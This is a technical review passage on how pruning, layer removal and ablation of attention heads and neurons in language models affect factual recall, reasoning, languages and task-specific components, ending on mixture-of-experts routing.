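They also pruned the attention and feed-forward weights of LLaMA-13B separately. On trivia questions, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. On the classification task, the two kinds of weights seemed equally important. This suggests that recall relies more on the feed-forward blocks, but those blocks contain about twice as many weights, so pruning the same percentage removed about twice as many. Removing more weights would hurt a fragile ability more than a robust one, even if both relied on the same blocks.

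### Facts against reasoning

Recall also seemed to weaken before reasoning when Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, applied SparseGPT to a 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They tested it on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, which the model had to answer without consulting any documents. Between 30% and 40% sparsity, the share of exactly correct MuSiQue answers fell from 14% to 6%, while AIME accuracy fell only from 63% to 57%, before dropping to 27% at 50% sparsity. Scores on two tests of logical and temporal reasoning held up until 60% sparsity or later.

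The evidence for this order comes from one model. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model answered only 1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly before pruning, so its score could barely fall. MuSiQue also requires reasoning, so its scores do not measure memory alone.

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *UNICOMP*. When they removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge benchmarks but only 40% of its score on reasoning benchmarks. They call this a "knowledge bias" of compression. The gap was smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept 90% and 79%.

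Part of the gap comes from guessing, because the knowledge tests are multiple-choice. The last column below shows how much of the Llama model's score above 25%, the level expected from guessing, remained after pruning. The model has to write out its answers on GSM8K and MATH-500, so those scores need no correction.

| Test | Unpruned | Pruned | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
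| MMLU | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.5% | 45.0% | 84% | 70% |
| HellaSwag | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 23.3% | 70% | none |
| GSM8K | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.6% | 25% | 25% |

Guessing inflates both averages. The reasoning average includes GPQA, on which the pruned model kept 70% of its original score while doing no better than chance. The knowledge average is also a poor measure of factual recall because it includes HellaSwag, which tests common sense about how everyday situations continue. MMLU, which depends more on academic knowledge, fell the most of the three knowledge tests shown. The corrected MMLU figure is still higher than the one for mathematics, but the gap between 43% and 25% is much smaller than the gap between 84% and 40%.

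Pruning also reduces a model's ability to produce answers more than its ability to choose them. Kurz and colleagues tested both abilities in Aya 23 8B after Wanda had removed half its weights using English calibration text. Accuracy on the English version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 55.2% to 48.3%, which kept 77% of the original score above chance. On questions with no answer options or supporting text, the score fell from 32.1 to 17.0, or 53% of the original. Both tests require knowledge, but a model that has partly lost a fact may still be able to pick it from a list.

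The studies also compared the abilities at different levels of sparsity. Von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 50% sparsity. At 50%, the large Llama model that Zhang, Kwek and colleagues tested had also lost more of its mathematics than of its recall, although its recall had begun to fall at a lower sparsity. Averaged over three runs, it kept 36% of its AIME score and 50% of its exactly correct MuSiQue answers. AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact sparsity at which the loss in difficult mathematics overtook the loss in recall is uncertain.

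"Reasoning" also covers tasks of very different difficulty. With half its weights pruned, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 87% of its score on GSM8K's school-level math problems and 90% of its above-chance score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, so pruning affected the two about equally. On the harder MATH-500 it kept only 56%. The studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Recalling facts without answer options and solving hard problems at length are both fragile, while picking an answer from a list and using information in the prompt are fairly robust.

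### Failing to finish an answer

A long answer can also fail for reasons other than bad reasoning. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several reasoning models with SparseGPT and looked at problems that the unpruned versions had solved. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the harder problems in MATH-500.

| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
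|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Did not finish | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Almost all the additional errors were unfinished answers. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the model's unfinished answers to MATH-500 problems already contained the correct result, typically 13% of the way through. The model then kept rechecking its work until it reached the 16,384-token limit. Raising the limit fourfold barely improved accuracy on AIME.

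Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the pruned model could still recognise when to stop by feeding it the unpruned model's solutions. At the point where the unpruned model had stopped thinking, the pruned model gave the stop signal a probability of 92% at 60% sparsity, but only 4% at 70%. They also found that adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, without changing any weights, made pruned models finish more often and raised their accuracy. The models could therefore find some of these answers without the missing weights. But most of the unfinished answers did not contain the correct result, so pruning probably did some damage to reasoning as well.

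### Removing whole layers

Long reasoning is even more sensitive to the loss of layers. When Wang and colleagues used ShortGPT to remove layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME score was close to zero once 10% of the layers were removed. They also varied the limit on thinking tokens from 512 to 8,192. The intact model improved as the limit rose, but the model gained little when two or three layers were missing.

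The pruned models often repeated themselves. One model that had lost a single layer correctly found that a number was divisible by 17, then kept repeating this. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions helped models that had lost two or three layers, but they still performed far worse than the original, and the gap widened as the thinking limit rose. Wang and colleagues describe the damage as structural. The repetition resembles what Nguyen and colleagues saw, although changing how the model sampled its words did not stop it.

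Removing a layer deletes both its important and its unimportant weights. This may be why removing a tenth of the layers can harm long reasoning more than removing half the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT. For the same reason, layer-removal experiments provide little evidence about the role of low-ranked weights.

Layer-removal experiments can show which layers a task needs, but the result depends on how researchers score the task. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU. When they scored the models by which answer option received the highest probability, or by the probability assigned to the text of an answer, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deep layers also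 caused large drops. The questions were the same each time, so the location of the stored knowledge cannot explain the difference. Generating an answer requires the model to produce a usable sequence of tokens, rather than rank fixed options once.

This result weakens another of Song and colleagues' conclusions, that knowledge depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. They measured commonsense knowledge with probability scores and GSM8K reasoning with generated answers, so the scoring method could account for much of the contrast. Comparing MathQA with HellaSwag avoids this problem because both were scored by probability. The harm extended into the middle layers on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, but was concentrated in the early layers on HellaSwag. The drops on MathQA were small, though, at no more than 8 percentage points.

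### Small weights and hard tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) proposed instead that hard tasks fail first because they need knowledge held in small weights, which look dispensable. The name refers to DNA that biologists once thought useless because it does not code for proteins.

They deleted the smallest weights first and compared easier and harder versions of the same task. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, they made MMLU harder by giving fewer worked examples or more answer options, and trivia questions harder by changing the amount of supporting text. In each case, performance fell more on the harder versions. Deleting 14% of the weights did not lower MMLU accuracy when the prompt included five worked examples, but it did when the prompt included none. As in the study by Kurz and colleagues, deleting weights also reduced the model's ability to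 recall facts from memory more than its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

The experiment with answer options shows why this pattern need not mean that small weights have a special role. A question with four options requires much the same knowledge as the same question with two, but leaves less margin for error. Yin and colleagues' scoring exaggerates this difference because it divides each drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. If damage reduced a model to guessing, a score of 70% on two-option questions would fall to 50%, a relative drop of 29%, while a score of 60% on four-option questions would fall to 25%, a relative drop of 58%. Performance on the harder version would appear to suffer twice as much, although the model had lost all its knowledge in both cases.

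Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern with Wanda and SparseGPT, which do not choose which weights to remove by size alone, so it seems to be a general effect of pruning rather than specific to removing small weights. The pattern was less clear with quantization, perhaps because rounding a weight preserves most of its value.

Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that small weights contain something useful. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, with its small weights intact, frozen or deleted, and in one version they let the deleted weights grow back during training. Freezing the smallest 90% of the weights did no harm on three easier tasks, and freezing the smallest 70% did no visible harm on three harder ones. Deleting the small weights reduced performance even when they could grow back. The values these weights had learned in pretraining therefore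 mattered more than the freedom to change them. Fine-tuning could not easily replace those values, but the experiments don't show that they served only hard tasks.

### Calibration text

Wanda and SparseGPT rank weights by their effect on the calibration text, usually a sample of English web pages. An ability rarely needed for this text may fail early because these methods rank the weights it depends on too low. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by replacing web text with examples from GSM8K, MATH and ARC. Llama 3.1 8B, pruned to 50% with SparseGPT, then scored 55% on GSM8K instead of 37%, with little loss in its knowledge scores. Part of its apparent weakness in reasoning had come from the choice of text. But SparseGPT also uses this text to adjust the remaining weights, so the improvement may partly come from a form of training on similar problems.

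Tian and colleagues use calibration text to separate general from task-specific weights. They compare the size of each input to a matrix on general text and on text from the target task. Inputs that are much larger on one kind of text count as specific to it, and the rest count as shared. For shared inputs, they add the two Wanda scores, so the corresponding weights are more likely to be kept. This is a practical way to protect a chosen task, but it classifies inputs by their size and not by the effect of removing them, so an input that is larger on medical questions may still be necessary for ordinary prose.

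Changing the calibration language gives stronger evidence that tasks depend on different weights. Kurz and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, calibrating on text in one of seven languages each time, and measured the pruned model's perplexity.

| Calibration text | Perplexity on Arabic | Perplexity on English |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| Arabic | 30.1 | 18.6 |
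| English | 44.5 | 16.5 |

All the pruned models lost the same number of weights, and Wanda did not adjust the ones that remained. Calibrating on Arabic text preserved Arabic better than calibrating on English text did, and the reverse held for English. This double dissociation means that some low-ranked weights must matter more for one language than for the other. Most low-ranked weights may still serve both languages, since even the model calibrated on Arabic kept much of its English.

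The effect was much less consistent on tests of knowledge and comprehension. Across models, tasks and pruning methods, calibrating in the language of the test beat calibrating in another language about two thirds of the time, often by less than the margin of error. For Aya 23 8B pruned with Wanda, German calibration text gave an English MMLU score of 48.6%, compared with 48.3% for English text. Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibrating in the target language protects features specific to that language but does little for those used for knowledge and reasoning in every language.

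They also compared which weights SparseGPT deleted from Llama 3 8B when calibrated on German, English or Chinese text. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of weights deleted for both divided by the number deleted for either. Two random selections of half the weights would overlap by about a third. In the first layer's query, key and value matrices, the overlap exceeded 95%. It was lower in the attention output and feed-forward down-projection matrices, especially in the early and late layers. This fits the view that early and late layers do more language-specific work, converting text into and out of a representation that several languages share.

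## Heads and neurons whose removal harms one ability

Pruning billions of weights can show that two abilities depend on somewhat different parts of a model, but not which parts. Some researchers instead look for a handful of heads or neurons whose removal ruins one ability but leaves the rest of the model working. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads and more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons. With so many candidates, a search that rewards selective damage may find it even in a model whose abilities largely share the same components.

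### Finding heads from random removals

Bair and colleagues used compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when almost all the numbers are close to zero. They disabled a random set of heads, measured the model's accuracy, and repeated this with other random sets. They then treated each score as a sum of separate effects:

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Here y lists the scores, β₀ is the score of the intact model, and x lists the effect of disabling each head. Φ is a table of ones and zeros that records which heads each run disabled, and ε is whatever the sum leaves out, including interactions between heads. With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 runs, many different lists x fit the scores. A method called the Lasso chooses the one that minimises

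(1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where M is the number of runs. The squared part measures how badly x fits the scores. The part with λ, a small constant, adds up the absolute sizes of all the effects, so it favours explanations in which few heads matter.

Suppose a model has seven heads and scores 80% when intact, and three runs give these results:

| Heads disabled | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 50% |
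| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 80% |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |

Removing head 5 might lower the score by 30 points, since it is the only head missing from both bad runs and present in the good one. Another possibility is that removing either head 1 or head 4 lowers the score by 30 points. Both explanations fit the results perfectly, but the effects add up to 30 if head 5 is responsible and to 60 if heads 1 and 4 are, so the Lasso selects head 5. Testing the heads one at a time would have taken seven runs.

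Bair and colleagues searched for the mathematics heads of Llama 3.1 8B using 100 runs, each scored on 100 GSM8K problems. Each run disabled about 20 heads, chosen so that every head was disabled in about two runs. They then disabled the five heads whose removal had the most harmful estimated effects and tested the model on the full benchmark. In a comparison of search methods, this lowered accuracy by 48.4 points. Testing every head separately and disabling the five whose removal did the most harm lowered it by 47.9 points but took 1,024 evaluations. A greedy search, which retests all the heads after each choice, produced a drop of 55.4 points and took 5,120 evaluations.

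The method can miss heads that compensate for each other's removal. Only about one run in 2,500 removes both heads in a given pair, so 100 runs would seldom reveal that removing both does much more harm than removing either one alone.

### Mathematics and code

Bair and colleagues repeated the search in six models. The general score in the table is the average of scores on HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task score is an average over three searches.

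| Model | GSM8K without its five maths heads | Change in general score | MBPP (programming) without its five code heads | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | −1.0 | 32.2% → 25.3% | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | −1.3 | 46.2% → 35.8% | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | −1.0 | 58.4% → 46.7% | −0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | −0.7 | 53.6% → 4.6% | −1.8 |
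| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | −1.0 | 37.6% → 2.7% | −3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | −0.2 | 36.0% → 0.0% | −2.2 |

Disabling five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 6, and lowered no other test score by more than 3 points on average.

All four general tests offer a choice of answers, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, and the pruning studies found that long answers fail early. A head needed for any long answer could therefore look specific to mathematics. For mathematics, Bair and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation. Removing the heads they found with GSM8K also reduced accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of simple sums with multiple-choice scoring, by 60 points. Removing the heads they found with Arithmetic reduced GSM8K accuracy by 37 points and the general score by only 0.2.

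Replacing the outputs of the GSM8K heads with average values instead of zeros reduced the loss in accuracy only from 41 points to 36, whereas using average values restored the models damaged by losing massive activations. The heads must therefore supply something that changes from problem to problem.

Two of the heads, in the sixteenth and seventeenth layers, account for most of the effect. Disabling only these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues point out that earlier research on how Llama 3.1 8B does arithmetic had identified the same pair, and had found that one attends mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This is a plausible reason why mathematics depends on them. It is much less certain that the other three heads belong on the list. With 100 runs, on average only a third of the top five heads matched the top five found by testing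 each head separately.

The evidence for code heads is weaker. In the Llama models, removing them lowered the MBPP score by only about a fifth. The Qwen models lost nearly all of their MBPP score, but MBPP and HumanEval, the other programming test, both require the model to write a program, so there is no equivalent of Arithmetic to rule out a general problem with long or carefully formatted answers. Such a problem is more plausible because even the intact Qwen 2.5 14B did far worse on GSM8K than the 7B model, which suggests that the scoring rejected many answers because of their format. Removing the code heads also lowered the 7B model's HellaSwag score by 9 points, although its general score fell by only 3.7 points.

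Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly, because disabling five heads usually lowered their scores by more points. But smaller models often started with lower scores. Measured by the share of the original GSM8K score lost, the smallest Llama depended most on its five mathematics heads. Without them, Llama 3.2 1B lost 69% of its score, the 3B model 62% and the 8B model 52%.

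### Universal heads

The heads specific to mathematics are necessary for it but not sufficient. The test of sufficiency was harsh, though, because removing most of a model's heads may leave it unable to process the question.

The searches sometimes returned heads whose removal harmed several abilities at once, which Bair and colleagues called universal heads and set aside. They found them in the first two layers of all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models. Disabling a single universal head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2%, both programming scores to zero and the general score by 38 points. With that head disabled, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP, it kept writing a function that checks whether a number is prime, whatever the problem was.

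"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, because the same damaged model could still produce rhymes and lists of swear words about as well as before. Removing another universal head in that layer cut accuracy on Arithmetic from 85% to zero and on HellaSwag from 79% to 32%, but accuracy on MMLU stayed at 68%. If the head held general knowledge or language ability, removing it should have affected MMLU too. The pattern looks more like a fault in how the model processes certain kinds of prompt or scores certain kinds of answer.

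Attention sinks may be part of the explanation. One universal head in the first layer attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, where massive activations usually appear. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head may help later heads attend to the marker. If so, it helps keep the network stable more than it supports any particular skill. They did not establish this for the other universal heads.

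Setting these heads aside also makes the remaining ones look more specific. Bair and colleagues stress that their search rewards only harm to the chosen task, not leaving other tasks intact. This is strong support for their claim that the heads are specific, but it doesn't apply to the filtering that followed. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one universal head harms GSM8K performance far more than removing any single mathematics head, so that head would come first in a list ranked only by harm to mathematics.

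### Regions for single languages

Zhang and colleagues made this kind of filtering a formal step when they looked for weights that serve one language. They had already described a core linguistic region that many languages share. They now took the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B for each of six languages, using the first-order score, and subtracted every weight that also appeared on another language's list:

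S*_Russian = S_Russian − (S_Arabic ∪ S_Spanish ∪ S_Chinese ∪ S_Korean ∪ S_Vietnamese)

As a control, they made similar lists of the lowest-scoring weights, again excluding those of the other languages. The table shows how removing the Russian weights changed perplexity.

| Language | Intact model | Highest-scoring Russian weights removed | Lowest-scoring Russian weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
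| Russian | 12.1 | 41.4 | 12.1 |
| Ukrainian | 9.4 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
| Italian | 14.9 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| Arabic | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Korean | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Removing the Russian weights harmed Russian and Ukrainian far more than the other nine languages in the comparison, none of which worsened by more than 10%. Removing the weights of any of the other five languages had a similar effect on that language and its close relatives. Russian's sensitivity to damage therefore can't explain the result, and the experiments amount to a double dissociation between languages. They agree with the pruning results of Kurz and colleagues, in which the language of the calibration text affected which language the pruned model retained best.

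The damage to Ukrainian shows that a region is "single-language" only relative to the languages used to find it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to the similar sentence structure of Russian and Ukrainian, but the two languages also share most of their alphabet, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Ukrainian was not one of the six languages they used for scoring. If it had been, the subtraction would have discarded the weights that scored highly for both languages, and the Russian region would have been smaller. The subtraction also causes the near absence of overlap between regions, which therefore isn't a finding about the model.

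They also tested the model on an Arabic version of MMLU, using only questions whose correct answer was not option A. Removing the Arabic region lowered accuracy from 25.6% to 1.5%, while removing the Vietnamese region left it at 26.7%. The intact model did hardly better than guessing. Accuracy fell because the damaged model had become much more likely to choose A, whose average probability rose from 0.36 to 0.64. The Arabic weights clearly affect how the model responds to Arabic questions, but the test can't show whether they store any of the answers.

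### Task-specific and shared neurons

Heads are convenient to search because there are relatively few of them. Most of a model's weights belong to its feed-forward neurons, and Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, looked for specialised ones in Qwen models that had already received extra training in mathematics or programming. They ran 800 prompts from the model's own field and 800 from each of two contrasting sets, questions about passages and everyday dialogue. They then scored each neuron by how much more active it was in the model's own field:

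selectivity = (μ_target − μ_other) / σ

Here μ is the neuron's average absolute activation on each kind of prompt, and σ is its standard deviation over all the prompts.

Removing the most selective 5% of neurons from every layer brought the models close to failure, and removing 10% reduced their accuracy on mathematics or programming to zero. Removing the least selective 10% lowered the 7B mathematics model's GSM8K score only from 94.5% to 92.2%. Performance on dialogue and passage questions, by contrast, stayed fairly stable when the most selective neurons were removed and fell most when the least selective ones were. Siam and colleagues also removed two different random selections of neurons, which harmed the target task more than removing the least selective neurons did.

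The neurons at the two ends of this ranking evidently have different functions, but it is less clear that the most selective ones are specific to mathematics or code. The accuracy tests are strict, since one wrong step can make an answer wrong. The tests of dialogue and passage questions measure how similar the damaged model's text is to the original model's, so a wrong answer can still score well. Siam and colleagues expected mathematics and code to share machinery, so they did not use code as a contrast for the mathematics models or mathematics as a contrast for the code models. Neurons that respond to symbols and numbers in general would therefore pass their test. The score also reflects how active a neuron is while the model reads a prompt, which may differ from how much the answer depends on that neuron.

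Direct comparisons of related tasks show that shared neurons matter a great deal. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) studied two vision-language models, which combine a language model with a component that encodes images. They used the same 12,000 images for four tasks: answering questions, reading text in the image, writing captions and matching images to text. They found the heads that mattered most to each task, then scored each neuron by how much less it contributed to the correct answer when they disrupted those heads.

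Disabling the top 1% of neurons for a task reduced performance on that task by an average of 18% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Disabling a random 1% reduced it by 1% and 2%, respectively. Wang, Hu and Jiang divided the top neurons into those that were top for only one task and those that were top for several. Disabling shared neurons generally did more harm than disabling task-specific ones, especially if the shared neurons were also top neurons for answering questions. The researchers describe these neurons as a hub that supports many visual tasks.

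Their main comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. For each task, it uses the most damaging group of neurons shared by two tasks and the most damaging group shared by three, but there is only one task-specific group. A neuron in the top 1% for several tasks is also likely to rank higher on each list than one that barely makes a single list. Even so, the results show that a list of neurons important for one task can't be read as a list of specialised neurons, because a large part of each list also served other tasks.

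### One fact, several question formats

Components could also specialise in something much narrower than a whole skill. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model uses the same components to recall a fact however the question is phrased. In a database, the same entry answers both an open question about the capital of France and a true-or-false question about whether Paris is the capital. If a language model stored facts this way, a fact learned in one format should be available in every other format the model can handle.

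They tested this prediction on OLMo 3 7B, using 105 checkpoints, copies of the model that its developers saved during training. The test covered 230 facts of five kinds, such as capitals, official languages and company headquarters. The model had to complete a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose from four options, pick the incorrect one of two options, or judge a statement true or false. In symbols, the prediction is

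E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t))

E(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact f in format t. E(f, other) is the first at which it gives f in any other format, and E(t) is the first at which it gives at least a quarter of all the facts in format t. For multiple choice, E(t) was about step 99,000. If the model could already name the capital of Peru in answer to an open question by then, it should also have been able to pick Lima from a list.

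Of the 1,380 pairs of a fact and a format, 1,031 could be used to test the prediction, and 47.9% of those violated it. In the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo, the violation rate was 50.3%. Changing the probability that counted as reliable from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference in the smaller model, but raising it to 0.8 cut the larger model's violation rate to 33.5%.

The definition of competence inflates these figures. When the model first counts as competent in a format, it may still be failing on three quarters of the facts in that format, and each of those facts that it already gets right in another format counts as a violation. Weak storage could also contribute, since a fact that the model stores once, but weakly, could succeed in an easy format long before it succeeds in a hard one. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that the model could pick from a list appeared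 on time in other formats, apart from true-or-false, at most 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts that it could produce without options. Weak storage explains the failures after multiple choice well, but it is a weaker explanation for facts that the model could produce and then failed to recognise.

Elhelo and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on a cutoff. If the only differences were that some facts are better known and some formats are easier, the log-probability of a correct answer should be roughly the sum of a fact effect and a format effect. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format explained a further 23% of the variation. This is evidence against the simplest kind of shared store, but a more realistic kind could produce the same result because a probability can't exceed 1. A well-known fact scores near that limit in every format, while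 an obscure fact's score can vary more between formats.

### Learned masks

The more direct evidence comes from disabling components. Elhelo and colleagues worked with instruction-tuned OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models, replacing sentence completion with questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands. For each pair of a fact and a format, they trained a mask, a list of switches that keeps or disables every attention head and feed-forward neuron. The training changes only the switches. It minimises a sum of four penalties:

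L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + βL_spar

The necessity penalty is small if disabling the selected components lowers the probability of the correct answer to chance. The specificity penalty is small if the model can still recall the same fact in other formats and other facts in the same format. The sparsity penalty, weighted by β, keeps the number of selected components small.

To compute the sufficiency penalty, Elhelo and colleagues replaced the word "France" in the question with meaningless letters, so that the question no longer identified the country. They then copied in the selected components' activations from a run with the original question. If the components carry enough information, the model should output "Paris" again. The same copying should not restore answers about other countries or in other formats.

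A switch that is either on or off has no gradient to follow, so training gradually adjusts an underlying number for each switch and rounds it to on or off. The gradient passes through as if there had been no rounding. The masks for one fact were trained in sequence, and each could use only components that no earlier mask for that fact had selected.

The detailed results are for OLMo 2 7B on facts about countries' official languages. Disabling the components for a fact in one format reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the selected activations into the garbled question recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. Results were similar in Gemma 2 27B, where accuracy fell by 10 to 93% on the targeted fact and format and changed by at most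 2% elsewhere.

The separation was cleaner for formats in which the model produces an answer than for those in which it chooses or judges one. On a scale where 0 means that the components can be disabled with complete success and no side effects, the first group averaged 0.11 and the second 0.21. One exception was in Gemma 2 27B, where copying the components for filling in the blank recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions about official languages, so these two formats evidently overlapped.

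In a test on Gemma 2 9B, disabling the components reduced accuracy on questions about which country a landmark is in by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. The remaining components could still supply these facts by another route, so a fact that seems removed in one answer format may still be in the model.

### Can the search create the specificity?

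The masks come from a search that is rewarded for finding specific subsets, among hundreds of thousands of components. Such a search can succeed even if every component serves every format. Suppose four neurons contribute to the score of the correct answer as follows:

| Neuron | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 | +2 | +3 |
| 4 | −2 | +1 |

Both formats have a total score of 4. Removing neurons 1 and 2 reduces the open-question score to 0 but leaves multiple choice at 4, because their effects on multiple choice cancel. Removing neurons 3 and 4 does the reverse. Each pair is also sufficient for one format. For example, keeping only neurons 1 and 2 gives 4 on the open question and 0 on multiple choice. The two pairs share no neurons and pass all three tests, yet each of the four neurons affects both formats.

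Each pair is specific when treated as a unit, and this is enough to predict what happens when someone disables the pair. This does not show that the model has stored the fact twice. When a search can combine thousands of neurons, there are many more chances to find such cancellations than there are in this example.

Elhelo and colleagues offer several replies to the objection. They tested the masks on wordings and facts that the search had not used. This shows that the masks do not merely fit the exact prompts they were trained on. The tests do not rule out cancellation, which can also hold for new wordings, and they included no new formats.

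They also argue that if the model had a shared store and a separate reading mechanism for each format, damage to the store would remove a fact in every format, and damage to a reading mechanism would remove every fact in its format. Neither happened. This is a good argument against a store and reading mechanisms built from separate components, but the four neurons above don't fit the description of either a store or a reading mechanism.

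Their last reply is that masks retrained without the rule against shared components worked about as well and still had little in common. For two formats of the same fact, about 5% of the neurons in at least one mask were in both, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. So the rule did not create the separation, but the specificity penalty might have, because it discourages selecting any neuron whose removal would harm another format.

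The experiment with written reasoning comes close to a test on an unseen format. For each fact, Elhelo and colleagues disabled the components of another format, choosing the format whose components did the most damage when removed. Direct answers lost at most 8% of their accuracy, but answers with reasoning lost 11 to 31%. They infer that written reasoning uses the components of several formats. Alternatively, the masks may do little harm to direct answers because they were trained to preserve them, and may be less specific on outputs they were not trained to preserve. Training masks on all but one format and testing them on the one left out would help decide between these explanations. Searching for components specific to one half of the wordings of a single format would also help. If that search succeeded about as well as the search for format-specific components, specificity between formats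 would mean much less.

When a search succeeds, many other sets of heads or neurons might also have worked. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined a method that uses a Lasso-style penalty to select neurons whose activity predicts false answers. In Gemma 3 4B, it selected between 4 and 10 of 348,160 neurons, depending on the set of questions. Disabling these neurons lowered accuracy on general trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while disabling random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The effect was small but statistically significant.

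The selected neurons were not unique. Of the 22 selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the method left out. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, the selections overlapped by only 45 to 69% on average. If several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty keeps one and drops the others more or less arbitrarily. Elhelo and colleagues also do not establish how many other subsets could pass their tests for the same fact and format.

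Correlated activity is less of a problem for the attention-head search, because Bair and colleagues chose at random which heads to disable. Even heads that are always active together were disabled in different runs, so their effects could be told apart. The two arithmetic heads both appear in every top-five list that Bair and colleagues give for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, whether the search tested heads singly or in groups, and whether it used word problems or simple sums. However, repeated searches with only 100 runs did not always find both.

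## Specialisation in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have to search an ordinary transformer for specialised heads or neurons, and the search itself can create some of the specificity they find. Mixture-of-experts models offer a more direct starting point. Each token passes through only a few of the experts in a layer, so researchers can record which experts process code, medical text or Chinese.

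### Routing

The router in each layer is a matrix P with one row per expert. Multiplying P by the token's vector h gives every expert a score. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ p_e E_e(h)

Here E_e(h) is the output of expert e, and p_e is its routing weight, which depends on its score. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of the model's 40 layers has 256 of these experts and uses 8 per token, so a token uses about 3% of the expert weights. Training usually includes a load-balancing penalty, which pushes the router to spread tokens evenly across experts.

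An expert that the router does not pick for a token adds nothing to that token's vector, so researchers can identify unused weights from routing records without removing any. Showing that a model needs an expert is harder. When Chen and Yao picked 8 experts at random for each token, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.6 to 117, so the experts are not interchangeable. But another expert might be able to replace a heavily used one, and a rarely used one may be essential. Super experts, for instance, matter because of their huge output at the first token, which may not show up in a count of the tokens routed to them.

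Which experts a model uses also depends on whether it is processing a prompt or generating an answer. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but much more on the answers that followed, because experts that had seemed idle on the prompts were needed for the answers.

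### Domains or tokens

Researchers disagree about what determines the router's choice of expert. *OpenMoE* (2024) reported that its model sent a given token to the same expert regardless of context, and that this assignment was fixed early in training. In such a model, an expert could seem to specialise in code merely because it handles brackets and semicolons.

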